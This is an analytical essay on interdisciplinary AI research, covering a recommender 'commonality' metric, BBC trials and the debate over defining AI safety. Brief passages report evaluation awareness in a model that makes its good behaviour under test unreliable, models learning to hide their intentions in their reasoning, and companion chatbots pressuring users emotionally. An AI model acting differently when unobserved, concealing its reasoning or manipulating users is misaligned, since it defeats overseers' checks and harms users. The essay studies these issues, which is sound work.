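AlphaFold2's team may have had more friction than Nowotny suggests, since she says little about how its members argued. The disciplines could work together quickly because biologists had already settled the hardest questions. They agreed on what a protein structure was, and since 1994 they had held a regular competition in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. The problem was difficult, but nobody disputed how to recognise a solution. There is no such agreement on how to tell whether a chatbot is manipulative, and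 a team that worked on that question as smoothly as AlphaFold2's would probably have taken one side's definition for granted.

This suggests, as a rough guide, that contest is worthwhile when people in several fields lack good reason to accept the question or the standard of success. An early argument may then keep them from answering the wrong question. If they do have good reason to accept both, more argument mainly causes delay. Nowotny says that too much friction can wreck a collaboration and too little can bring it to a standstill, but gives no way of telling how much is right.

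Her idea of friction is also broader than the agonistic mode. It includes slow negotiation, clashes of interest and the effort of learning another field's vocabulary, none of which has to change a discipline's assumptions. She ends by hoping for a culture that builds bridges between the sciences and the humanities, much as Klein and colleagues do. She also calls technology companies' warnings that AI might wipe out humanity a "willful distraction" without discussing the reasons AI safety researchers give for taking the danger seriously, though engaging with those reasons would have tested her advice.

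### When contest hardens into camps

Insularity is a known risk of the agonistic mode, and it may already be affecting humanities scholars who study AI. Electrostani's *Humanities AI in 2025* (2025), a blogger's report of a conference at Lehigh University, says that critics and enthusiastic academic users of AI often have "non-intersecting conversations". The critics had been hardening their position against what they called the "plagiarism machine". A third group accepted much of the criticism but wanted to work out good practice for scholars who were going to use AI anyway. This is one person's impression of one conference, but it fits with what Klein and colleagues say, that people outside the humanities rarely read or cite humanities research on AI.

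Critics need somewhere apart from engineers to develop an argument before they are asked for a working alternative. Agre pointed out that the field's dissidents had never formed a school, and he might have got further if they had. But a concept that circulates only among critics can't change what engineers take for granted, and the critics may never learn where it fails.

A shared task makes it harder for people to talk past one another. In the dispute over the Obama photograph, each side could use its own sense of "bias" for days because nobody had to produce anything. Suppose a few people from each side had been asked to agree on what a repaired version of the program would do. Some would have been satisfied with a sharper picture of Obama, while others would have asked who wanted to identify people from blurred photographs, and why. The group would then have had to decide whether that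 question was part of the repair.

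## A worked case: media scholars and computer scientists build a metric

Georgina Born, who devised the 2008 scheme with two co-authors, has worked on a shared task of this kind herself. She and Gustavo Ferreira, another media scholar, spent a year working with two computer scientists, Andres Ferraro and Fernando Diaz (then at Google). They studied recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, films or books a streaming service shows each user.

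In *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023), Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues write that the media scholars and computer scientists taught each other the research they needed. They translated terms, questioned whether key concepts were relevant, and changed some of them in response. Together they developed a new metric called "commonality", which measures how far a recommender familiarizes a whole population with chosen kinds of work, including people who had shown no interest in them.

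### The case against personalisation alone

Developers usually judge a recommender by personalisation, meaning how well its suggestions match each user's tastes. They score each user's list and average the scores. This suits a commercial service, because satisfied users stay and keep paying. Born and her co-authors agreed that personalisation is a good property of a recommender but argued that it should not be the only aim.

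Their main objection was that individual scores don't measure how recommendations affect a society. A service that makes billions of recommendations may gradually change which music a country knows, even if every listener is content. The team's follow-up essay, *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content*, adds that recommenders treat taste as fixed because they work from records of what people have already played, although taste develops when a work goes beyond what its audience expected. The essay also argues that personal lists leave people with fewer works in common to talk about.

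The objection about society rests partly on the hypothesis that the effects of personalised recommendations accumulate. Ferraro and colleagues call this their "founding assumption" and say that researchers in the field have not yet studied those effects. The studies they cite support narrower claims, such as that music recommenders give male artists more exposure than female ones.

### A principle from broadcasting

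The team turned to public service media such as the BBC, which answer to the public and are supposed to be independent of government, for an alternative aim. One of their principles is universality, which can mean that everyone has access to the service or that it offers every type of programme. The team was most interested in a third meaning, that a broadcaster should serve minorities as well as majorities and give them some shared experiences.

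They combined universality with diversity, so that the shared experiences would include work by people the media tend to neglect. They quote the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who wrote that the quality of life for black people and ethnic minorities "depends on the whole society knowing more about the 'black experience'".

Hall's remark helps to explain why an average would be inadequate. If a service often recommends films by black directors, but only to people who already watch them, its average may be high even though nobody else learns about these films.

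### From the principle to a formula

The calculation starts with a category that an editor has chosen to promote, such as films by women or music from West Africa. For each rank in a user's list, the researchers calculate recall, the share of the category that has appeared by that point. If the category contains two films and one is among the first three items, recall at rank 3 is 0.5.

Most people don't read a list to the end, so the researchers weight each recall figure by the chance that the user stops at that rank. For rank k the chance is (1−γ)γ^(k−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the user's patience. With γ = 0.5, the chance is 0.5 at the first item, 0.25 at the second and 0.125 at the third. The sum of the weighted figures is the user's familiarity with the category:

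familiarity = sum over all ranks k of (1−γ)γ^(k−1) × recall at k

The system's commonality is the product of all the users' familiarity scores. If one treats each score as a probability and the users as independent, the product is the probability that every user has become familiar with the category.

Take lists of three items, a category of two items, and γ = 0.5. A user's familiarity depends on where the two items appear:

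| User stops at | Chance | Recall, items at ranks 1 and 3 | Recall, items at ranks 1 and 2 | Recall, items at ranks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Familiarity** | | **0.5** | **0.625** | **0.25** |

If three users all see the items at ranks 1 and 3, each scores 0.5, and commonality is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If two of them instead see the items at ranks 1 and 2, while the third sees them at ranks 2 and 3, the two higher scores keep the average at 0.5. Commonality falls to 0.625 × 0.625 × 0.25, or about 0.098, because in a product the higher scores only partly offset the lower one. If the third user saw neither item, commonality would be zero whatever the other two scored.

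*Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), the first paper on the metric, calls this approach "very conservative" and defends it as a guard against systematic neglect. The approach also produces extremely small numbers. If each of 6,040 users had a familiarity of 0.5, commonality would start with more than 1,800 zeros after the decimal point. The researchers therefore use its logarithm, which ranks systems in the same order.

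Ranking systems by this product is equivalent to ranking them by the geometric mean of their users' scores. Researchers who evaluate search engines already used geometric means, so the mathematics was not new. The media scholars contributed a reason to prefer the geometric mean here, and the idea that an editor should choose what to count.

### Tests on films, music and books

The 2022 paper used a public dataset of about a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to some 3,900 films. The categories included films by women, independent films, and films from regions such as West Africa and Southeast Asia. The researchers ranked about twenty recommender systems by commonality and by older measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

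The correlation between commonality and a standard measure of accuracy for individual users was τ = −0.45, so systems that matched people's tastes better tended to score lower on commonality. The most accurate system had very low commonality. A program that put films in random order scored much higher, presumably because it gave everyone some chance of seeing the neglected films. A high commonality score therefore doesn't show that users would want the list of films.

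In 2023 the team added music, with 18,711 listeners and 28,341 items, and books, with 7,279 readers and 37,232 titles. They also changed how they combined categories. Averaging had allowed one category with a much larger value to swamp the others, so they now ranked the systems within each category and added up the ranks. These are some of the new correlations with commonality:

| Older measure | Films | Music | Books |
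|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each user (NDCG) | −0.205 | 0.450 | 0.072 |
| Fairness between categories (squared divergence) | 0.348 | 0.636 | −0.647 |
| Variety within each user's list (EILD) | 0.730 | 0.853 | 0.782 |

The conflict between commonality and accuracy looks much weaker here. It shrank on the same film ratings, probably because of the new way of combining categories. In music, the more accurate systems tended to have higher commonality. A service may have to give up some personalisation to gain commonality, but this trade-off is less general than the first paper suggested.

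Ferraro and colleagues also overstate the metric's novelty when they say in their introduction that it is not correlated with existing ones. It correlates strongly with variety. A τ of 0.853 means that the two metrics rank a pair of systems in the same order roughly 93% of the time, and for films the figure is about 87%. A broadcaster that already tracked variety would often pick the same system. The exceptions still matter, because they may be cases in which some users get plenty of variety and others get almost none.

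Commonality remained fairly robust when the researchers deleted some of the category labels, which is useful because real catalogues have missing labels. The researchers also tried to raise commonality by adding promoted works to users' lists. For each place in a user's list, a program picked the next item from the personalised list with probability p, and otherwise from a list of promoted works. With p at 0.8, about one place in five would go to a promoted work. As the promoted share grew, commonality rose and accuracy declined smoothly, so a service could choose how much accuracy to give up for more commonality.

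All these tests used old ratings and listening records, so they show how the metric behaves but did not affect what anyone watched or listened to.

### What came of the broadcasters' trials

According to the 2023 paper, the researchers wanted to influence recommender design in general and did not aim to intervene in public service media. But broadcasters took an interest, and the work entered a stage the researchers had not planned. *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report on the European Union's research site CORDIS covering the period to September 2024, mentions collaborations with the BBC and Radio Canada to try the metric on their recommenders.

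Born describes the BBC trial in an interview, *Examining the influence of AI on music*. Her team spent a year applying the metric to the BBC's historical audience data, and she says "the evidence is that it works". One test looked at *Americast*, a programme about American politics that personalised recommendations tended to send to some groups and not others. When editors "pinned" it, fixing its place in the recommendations, all six demographic groups the BBC regards as its core audience converged on it. The other test looked at the Proms, a classical music festival whose audience is mostly older and better off. Born says pinning would bring in more young people and people from lower socio-economic groups.

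These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Born gives no figures and does not say whether the groups converged on *Americast* by listening to it or only by having it on their screens. This matters because pinning raises commonality almost by definition. If an editor puts one programme at the top of everybody's list and that programme is the whole category, every user's familiarity is as high as the formula allows, even if they all scroll past it. To test whether pinning creates a shared experience, the BBC could pin a programme for a random half of its users and compare how many people in each group played it and for how long.

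For Radio Canada, the interview mentions interest from Canada's public broadcaster, and from Australia's, but no results.

Other evidence suggests that the BBC was still some way from a settled alternative to personalisation. In October 2025, three years after the first commonality paper, the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures, which the BBC hosts, published *The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (2025). It says that public broadcasters have talked about "public service algorithms" for many years but the outcomes "remain elusive", and it identifies metrics for public service values as a research gap. In August 2026 the BBC's new director-general, Matt Brittin, formerly of Google, proposed creating a public service algorithm, according to Satellifacts' *BBC : le DG Matt Brittin, ex-Google, propose la création d'un algorithme* (2026). A month later he said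 that the BBC must be an "antidote to the algorithm", as Pennington reports in *BBC must be an 'antidote to the algorithm'* (2026). The idea behind commonality therefore has support at the top of the BBC, whatever happens to the metric itself.

### Contest or synthesis?

In *Music and AI Futures*, an announcement for a lecture in Melbourne, Born calls her work with computer scientists "agonistic interdisciplinarity", in which both sides want to move beyond their disciplines as they stand. The 2023 paper contrasts the collaboration with the service mode but says it builds towards "new, higher-level syntheses", which sounds like the integrative mode.

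The team's aims were agonistic. They contested the assumption that one can judge a recommender user by user and then take an average. They also proposed a wider, sociotechnical idea of a recommender, which includes editors, audiences and the communities whose knowledge the editors draw on. But the metric they built is integrative, because it combines a principle from media theory with standard tools from computing, such as recall, ranked lists and a model of when people stop reading.

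The media scholars gave up more than the computer scientists. They had to leave much of the concept of universality out of the formula, while the computer scientists accepted a new aim and kept most of their methods. The main outlets were also in computing. The first paper appeared at a conference on recommender systems, and CORDIS lists a 2024 version in a computing journal, so specialists in recommenders probably did most of the formal reviewing. Born says in her Melbourne announcement that music researchers from different disciplines do not have equal authority, and that there is increasingly a "hierarchy of knowledges" among them.

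Still, the new assumption lets people distinguish the two systems in the worked example, which they could not do by looking only at averages. Engineers can check this without agreeing with Born about culture.

### What the number leaves out

A critic could say that the team reduced a contested idea about democracy to a product of recall scores. The team concedes part of this in a follow-up essay. A public, in the team's sense, consists of people who know that they share an experience. Viewers of a national broadcast knew that their neighbours were probably watching too, but a listener who finds a promoted song in a playlist labelled as her own doesn't know that a million others were given it. The team blames much of this on interfaces, which could mark some items as shared.

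The formula also measures familiarity with a category, so two users can contribute to commonality without seeing any of the same works. A new label would not fix this. Suppose the category again contains two films, and each user's list of three has one of them at rank 1. Each user scores 0.4375 whether they see the same film or different ones. If they see different films, they may gain similar knowledge of West African cinema, but they can't discuss a film that only one of them has seen. The problem doesn't arise when the category is a single programme, as with *Americast*.

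The team also cannot easily show that commonality measures what they care about. A company can check whether accurate recommendations keep subscribers, but Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable later outcome to check their metric against, so they rely on conceptual argument. Commonality is an unvalidated proxy for a construct they call cultural citizenship, meaning people's ability to take part in a shared and varied culture. A long trial could help if researchers asked users of two different recommenders what they know about other groups' music and whether they talk about it with anyone outside their own group.

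The best defence of the metric is that developers improve what they can measure, and they will probably give a principle without a metric less weight than personalisation, which has several. Ferraro and colleagues say that a new metric is not enough to achieve their goals. The danger is that a broadcaster will adopt the formula and skip the other work those goals require, as happened when educational AI borrowed validation methods from educational science.

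### Who chooses the categories

The rest includes the editors, who make most of the political choices. The formula gives the same score to a system that familiarises everyone with films by women and one that familiarises everyone with films praising the government. Ferraro and colleagues assume a democratic media environment, and they want editors to answer to "value communities", groups of people who know and care about a kind of work and argue about what is good in it, such as fans of a musical genre.

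This is a reasonable ideal, but the team has only described it, not built it. They do not explain how a community would overrule an editor, or who would speak for it when its members disagree. In the experiments, the researchers stood in for the editors and chose the categories themselves. Their choices were defensible, since other studies had found the same groups under-represented. But a different team might have promoted regional dialects, religious music or work by poor people, and the systems would have ranked differently. Viewers may also go elsewhere if they suspect somebody is trying to improve them, and the researchers cannot test for this with old data.

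Personalisation involves such choices too. The BBC's own developers write in *Recommenders with values* that recommendations are "in effect editorial choices at scale". A company that maximises listening time has decided what to promote, and its listeners have no editor to complain to. Commonality at least requires someone to write down the categories, so other people can dispute them.

### A course for computing students

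The metric came out of Music and Artificial Intelligence (MusAI), a five-year programme that Born directs and the European Research Council funds. Its researchers use music to study how AI affects culture. They have examined start-ups that sell AI-generated music, streaming platforms in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and how data scientists model musical genres. Two composers have also written critically about their own use of machine learning. CORDIS lists three of the programme's projects as joint work between computer scientists and scholars from the social sciences and humanities: the metric, a study of genre, and a course for computing students.

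MusAI's leaders think that applying ethics to AI is not enough to change how engineers develop it. They see "ethics and AI" as mainly a set of constraints, and want students to learn to design something different, as the commonality team did. They say they aim to help transform the culture of AI development in universities and industry.

Pelinski, Green and Born, three of the people behind the course, report in *Prototyping Radically Interdisciplinary Music AI Pedagogies* (2026) that it lasted eight weeks and had teachers from anthropology, science and technology studies, music, creative practice and computing, among other fields. They wanted students to be able to describe a problem that is both social and technical, to think about the limits of their own work, and eventually to build better systems.

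MusAI's teachers wrote their own syllabus for the course, whereas Harvard's ethics modules have to fit into a computing lecturer's. This let them ask what music AI does to culture before anyone had turned the question into a technical exercise. But their course may reach fewer students, since a module inside a required course reaches students who would never sign up for a critical one.

Pelinski and colleagues found communication across disciplines particularly challenging, as well as the clash between how the social sciences and humanities are taught and how science and engineering are taught. A student used to problem sets with correct answers may not know what to do in a seminar where the teachers disagree, and an anthropologist may not know how to mark a computer program.

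The teachers' evidence comes from their experience of teaching the course and from interviews with students. This is a good way to find out what went wrong in a first version, but students may be too polite to criticise a course to the people who teach it. The teachers would learn more by having students evaluate a recommender before the course and a similar one afterwards. Outside markers could then count how many students asked who had chosen the measure of success and what could replace it.

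## Who decides what counts as an AI safety problem

MusAI's students were learning to ask who had chosen the measure of success. The same question applies to AI safety research as a whole, because somebody has to decide which harms to try to prevent.

No single body decides. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that lawmakers have used "safety" in different senses. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the harms that a safe system avoids, while California's later bill SB 1047 mainly addressed catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause. Companies decide for themselves in their safety frameworks, which state what model capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss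 of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm.

Researchers also decide what counts as a safety problem, through their forums and funders. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarise a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community. She described a well-organised group with its own vocabulary, founding texts and prize competitions, and a forum that accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts. Such a group can spread ideas quickly, but newcomers who define harm differently have to persuade the people who chose the current definition.

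### Safety as the prevention of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. This definition covers research on bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power in private hands, as well as research on AI-assisted terrorism and on systems that escape human control.

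The two philosophers think that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but use a narrower one in practice. Some treat safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, so they count work as safety research only if it uses engineers' methods.

Their evidence is mostly quotations from papers and mission statements, but counts of published work support the same conclusion. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. But the two communities overlap, since just over half the authors in this network had published work with keywords from both.

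Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This gap partly reflects the method, because Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly and told the models to count most work on social bias as ethics. But only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety, and that result doesn't depend on how the models sorted them. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and similar safeguards harm speakers of African American English were classed as ethics, although car makers would call an airbag that injured short drivers a safety fault.

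To argue that the broad definition is also the best one, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what a concept of AI safety is for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good concept should explain why the field's standard topics belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The catastrophe definition explains the field badly, because much standard work, such as making models harder to trick, concerns present systems and applies to harms of any size.
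3. The engineering definition leaves out theoretical work, such as the question of whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.
4. The prevention of harm is what all the standard topics have in common.
5. A community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent will prevent more of it than one that adds a further restriction.

The step about explanation in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is persuasive. They observe that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training data contained both. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss what hate speech could teach it about that shared cause.

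The last premise is the weakest. It compares a broad community that ranks projects correctly with narrow ones that can't, but adopting a broad definition doesn't ensure that projects are ranked correctly. Suppose a funder has three grants to give, and the three most valuable projects all concern loss of control. A committee that judges merit well will fund all three under either definition. A committee that divides money among subfields to avoid conflict might fund only one of them under the broad definition, but all three under the narrow one. If the best projects concern bias instead, the narrow definition excludes them. Which definition prevents more harm therefore depends on how real committees behave, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about that.

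They do answer a related worry, that catastrophic risks would get less attention. They say work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to. But nobody can estimate the harm from an AI takeover with much precision, so a committee could not easily tell whether this work deserved priority. They also suspect, without defending the claim, that work on catastrophes will turn out to have no more merit than other work.

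The definition also leaves the argument over what counts as a harm outside AI safety, even though it includes more harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude many questions about power and legitimacy because these are not naturally questions about harm. They add in a footnote that safety research assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it, so work that disputes either assumption often falls outside the field. This definition would suit the service and integrative modes better than the agonistic one.

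### What a technical agenda leaves out

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science*. In its opening, which appears in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while they cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda attracting this support could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which considers people and institutions as well as software, could limit the dangers of AI.

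Lazar helped to organise that November's Stanford workshop, where Ahmed spoke. He told the participants that setting goals such as "safety" requires deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell then gave a mathematical reason for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when a machine maximises an incomplete measure of what someone wants. Suppose a company tunes a video feed to increase viewing time and advertising sales, but leaves its users' sleep out of the calculation. Once the easy gains are gone, extra viewing can cut into sleep because nothing in the calculation protects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, maximising the incomplete measure for long enough leads to results that are arbitrarily bad by the complete measure.

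Safety researchers use arguments like this to explain why a powerful AI system with slightly wrong goals could be disastrous. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the proof still works if each omitted item is something that a different group of people cares about. The groups whom the designers leave out then end up worse off than before. The proof assumes that the things people want are independent, which is often false. If late-night viewers also cancel their subscriptions, the company has a reason to protect their sleep. Still, the argument gives even someone with a narrow, technical idea of safety a reason to ask whose interests a measure omits.

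Oduro and Kneese give a more practical example in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society. US investigators studied two crashes of self-driving cars that companies were testing on public roads. Both cars had appropriate technical safety measures, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to do so, so an engineer who tested only the cars would have passed them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues more generally, from past disasters, that safety is a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines, and that a claim about one component means little without a context of use.

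Oduro and Kneese want the US government to hire specialists in the humanities and social sciences without also requiring technical skills, to make suppliers carry out sociotechnical evaluations, and to include these disciplines in all its AI standards. The hiring advice would open jobs to the kind of researcher who, Gates found, had almost no chance in AI safety. The crashes only partly support this advice. They show that someone has to study the operators, but, as Oduro and Kneese acknowledge, safety engineers have long done so. The case for hiring an ethnographer is stronger when the question is why a company put a bored operator in the car.

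Nelson (2026) has since set out a larger programme in *Field Theory*. She describes AI as a question for social science, because theories of work, authority and inequality that scholars developed for factories and bureaucracies may not fit it. She also describes it as an object to study, from the mines that supply its minerals to the workers who label its data, and as a research tool that can, for instance, analyse millions of documents at once. She warns that social scientists who wait until AI is entrenched will only be able to record its effects.

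Nelson's treatment of opacity shows how a social scientist can change the question. Engineers ask how to understand a model whose workings are hard to interpret, while Nelson asks why companies release systems they don't fully understand and keep the details secret. Her answer is that opacity is profitable. Both questions need answers, since a company could publish all its training data and still not know how the model reaches its conclusions.

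Nelson also sees a strong case for social scientists to refuse proprietary models entirely, because companies can change or withdraw a model without warning, and then nobody can check the research. This makes sense for models used as research tools, but it would be a mistake to stop studying the models themselves, because people need independent research most on the systems they use most. Nelson and two colleagues did such research when they asked five popular chatbots about US elections and routinely got inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

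### The case for a narrower field

Some risks from advanced AI do arise inside the model, and institutional reform will not detect them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries, gives an example. When the testing organisation Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6, the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment. A sociologist might explain why a company would release such a model anyway. But even an honest company under perfect regulation would need better tests, or a way to read the model's internal workings, to find out whether it behaves differently when it does not detect that it is being observed.

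If humans lose control of an AI system more capable than they are, they may not get a second chance. Specialists should therefore work on this problem before it occurs, even if it is unlikely. A biased hiring tool also does real harm, but people can withdraw it and compensate its victims.

A narrow field can also move faster, because its members share methods and know what a solution would look like. The Singapore Consensus covers technical research and excludes research on AI policy. It compares cooperation on AI safety to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers. Its contributors included staff of American and Chinese companies, who can probably agree more easily on how to test a model for dangerous abilities than on who should hold power over it. Roytburg and Miller note that calls for justice or inclusion can be hard to turn into changes an engineer could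 make to a model.

Widening the definition of AI safety could spread money and attention thinly. It could also help a company avoid the hardest work. If every reduction in harm counts equally as safety, a company can publish a long safety report about politer answers and clearer privacy settings while neglecting the question of whether it can still control its most capable model.

These reasons justify having a specialised technical field, but they are weaker grounds for reserving the word "safety" for it, because officials who ask for safety experts will then hear only from technical experts. The best evidence against this restriction is in the Singapore Consensus itself, which says that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods" and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Why companies don't use the methods they already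 have is therefore among the most useful questions in AI safety, but it is outside the document's scope. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had already called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient.

Stephen Casper, one of the 2026 document's lead writers, makes a similar argument in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He agrees that technical people should work on technical problems, but denies that safety is a property of a model. He also asks who benefits when companies present catastrophe as a problem of alignment, given that solving it their way might bring them trillions of dollars. That financial interest is a reason to check the companies' reasoning, but it doesn't show that alignment is the wrong priority.

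A narrow definition of AI safety doesn't guarantee that researchers will concentrate on the problems it names. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming by those systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. The figure understates the work on catastrophe, since companies publish much of theirs outside conferences and many researchers study the inner workings of models to help prevent catastrophe. Still, conference researchers have spent most of their effort on the problems that are easiest to score automatically.

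### When safety goals conflict

Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope that researchers on different harms will learn from one another, but sometimes a measure that reduces one harm increases another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things that people mean when they call an AI system aligned:

- **Task reliability:** it does what its developers or users want.
- **Social judiciousness:** it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
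- **Takeover avoidance:** it doesn't work towards undesirable outcomes of its own.

A recommender that keeps people clicking is reliable, but it may addict or polarise them. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but it also makes it more competent, which worries people who fear that a future system will use its competence against its overseers. Training a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of its written reasoning makes it look better but teaches it to hide its intentions.

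These conflicts have been argued for but not measured. Jha and colleagues suggest studying how often reducing invented facts also increases abilities that a scheming system could use, which would show whether the conflict matters in practice. They accept that some measures, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, serve several goals at once.

If the conflicts are real, a broad field's progress isn't simply the sum of its members' successes. But a narrow field is worse off, because its members may not notice the problems they cause for others. Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences use separate reviewers for the different kinds of alignment work, and that researchers say which kind they mean when they talk to policymakers. Both kinds could still appear at the same conference, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want.

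### Social norms as inherited data

Most engineers who train a model to behave acceptably never meet a social scientist, so their idea of what is acceptable has to come from somewhere else. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, looked for its source. They began with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Keywords and automatic sorting reduced these to 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts and kept 281 papers about the social side of alignment in text-based systems. The papers fell into seven groups:

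| What the papers treat alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Satisfying people's preferences | 75 |
| Matching values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Reducing bias and unfairness | 45 |
| Obeying safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting particular users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent | 17 |

The annotators labelled the target behaviour in each paper, most often as "underspecified". In the group of papers on preferences, researchers usually relied on people's ratings of answers and did not ask which values lay behind the ratings.

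In the group on safety constraints, social norms typically took the form of collections of harmful prompts, lists of what the model should refuse, and scoring rules. Researchers often took these from existing datasets without checking whether they were valid or represented the people affected. For example, a list might mark any question about buying cannabis as harmful. A team in another country, where shops sell it legally, could train its model on the list and accurately report that the model refuses 98% of the requests marked harmful, even though some of those refusals are mistakes.

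Dönmez and Falenska read only some of the papers in this group closely, so "often" is their judgement, not a count. They also covered only English-language papers from one research community.

By the four tests, this is a very limited form of the service mode. Engineers set the question of how to make a model refuse reliably. They can change the model's behaviour, but the norm is fixed before they start. The result is judged by a scoring rule, and the developers decide what to release. Irving and Askell's proposal would at least have included a social scientist who could object if the experiment was measuring the wrong thing, whereas here the engineers have only a downloaded list of forbidden prompts.

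Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers to state what behaviour they want, which norm it rests on and whose norm that is, and to choose a suitable social science theory. This would considerably improve the service that social science provides to engineers, but the work would be integrative only if the theory could change too. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that such theories can clarify values without settling which ones should govern a model.

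Developers can also ask the public what rules a model should follow. At the Stanford workshop, Google DeepMind researchers described discussion groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans, whose views produced rules that differed from the developers' own. Anthropic had let about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a model and vote on them. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias. In both projects the public helped write the rules, but the company had already decided that it needed a list of rules. Audience members asked whether advocacy groups should have been there, and whether a private company should run such a process at all.

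### One question posed three ways

Whether emotional reliance on chatbots counts as a safety problem depends on who defines the field. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists harm to users' mental health among its priorities, but researchers focused on future catastrophes might ignore such reliance.

In the service mode, developers ask whether the next version of their chatbot will make users more reliant on it. Psychologists supply a questionnaire and a cut-off score. The company gives the new version to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares scores after three months. The Singapore Consensus similarly recommends trials of mental-health effects with a gradual release, as for a new medicine, and monitoring to identify vulnerable users. Such a trial could stop a harmful update before it reached millions of people.

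The results of a survey on AI dependence would depend on its questionnaire. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares existing scales of AI dependence with young adults' accounts of their own use. One item on the scales is about always needing chatbots to be available. A programmer with a deadline and a widower who talks only to a chatbot might both agree with it, for different reasons.

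An integrative team would therefore begin by working out what kind of reliance is harmful. The psychologists might bring attachment theory, which *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes as the idea that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. Engineers try to make chatbots seem safe and reliable, so attachment alone can't be the harm. The team might settle on reliance that replaces other support, or that leaves people distressed when the chatbot changes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that users who had grown used to a companion's affection could suffer when its behaviour changed. The engineers would then have to treat updates as a possible cause of harm, even those meant to reduce reliance. The psychologists would have to revise a theory about partners who have needs of their own and whose behaviour a company can't suddenly change.

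An agonistic team would ask why everyone is looking for the problem in the user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people describe AI companions that said they had needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. The company may depend on her subscription more than she depends on the chatbot. The team would study how the product's design and price relate to whether its users have other people to turn to. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* said "it feels like I have no one else". The team might remove the chatbot's pleas, change how the company charges, pay for a local social club, and see which of these made it easier for people to leave. Engineers would give up the idea that they can fix reliance by adjusting the model's answers, and psychologists would stop treating it as a personal trait that they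 can measure with a questionnaire. The team would also have to take seriously a user who says that the relationship is good for her and that she doesn't want to leave.

Even a researcher who cares only about keeping control of AI has a reason to join such a team, because people who love a chatbot may fight any attempt to switch it off.
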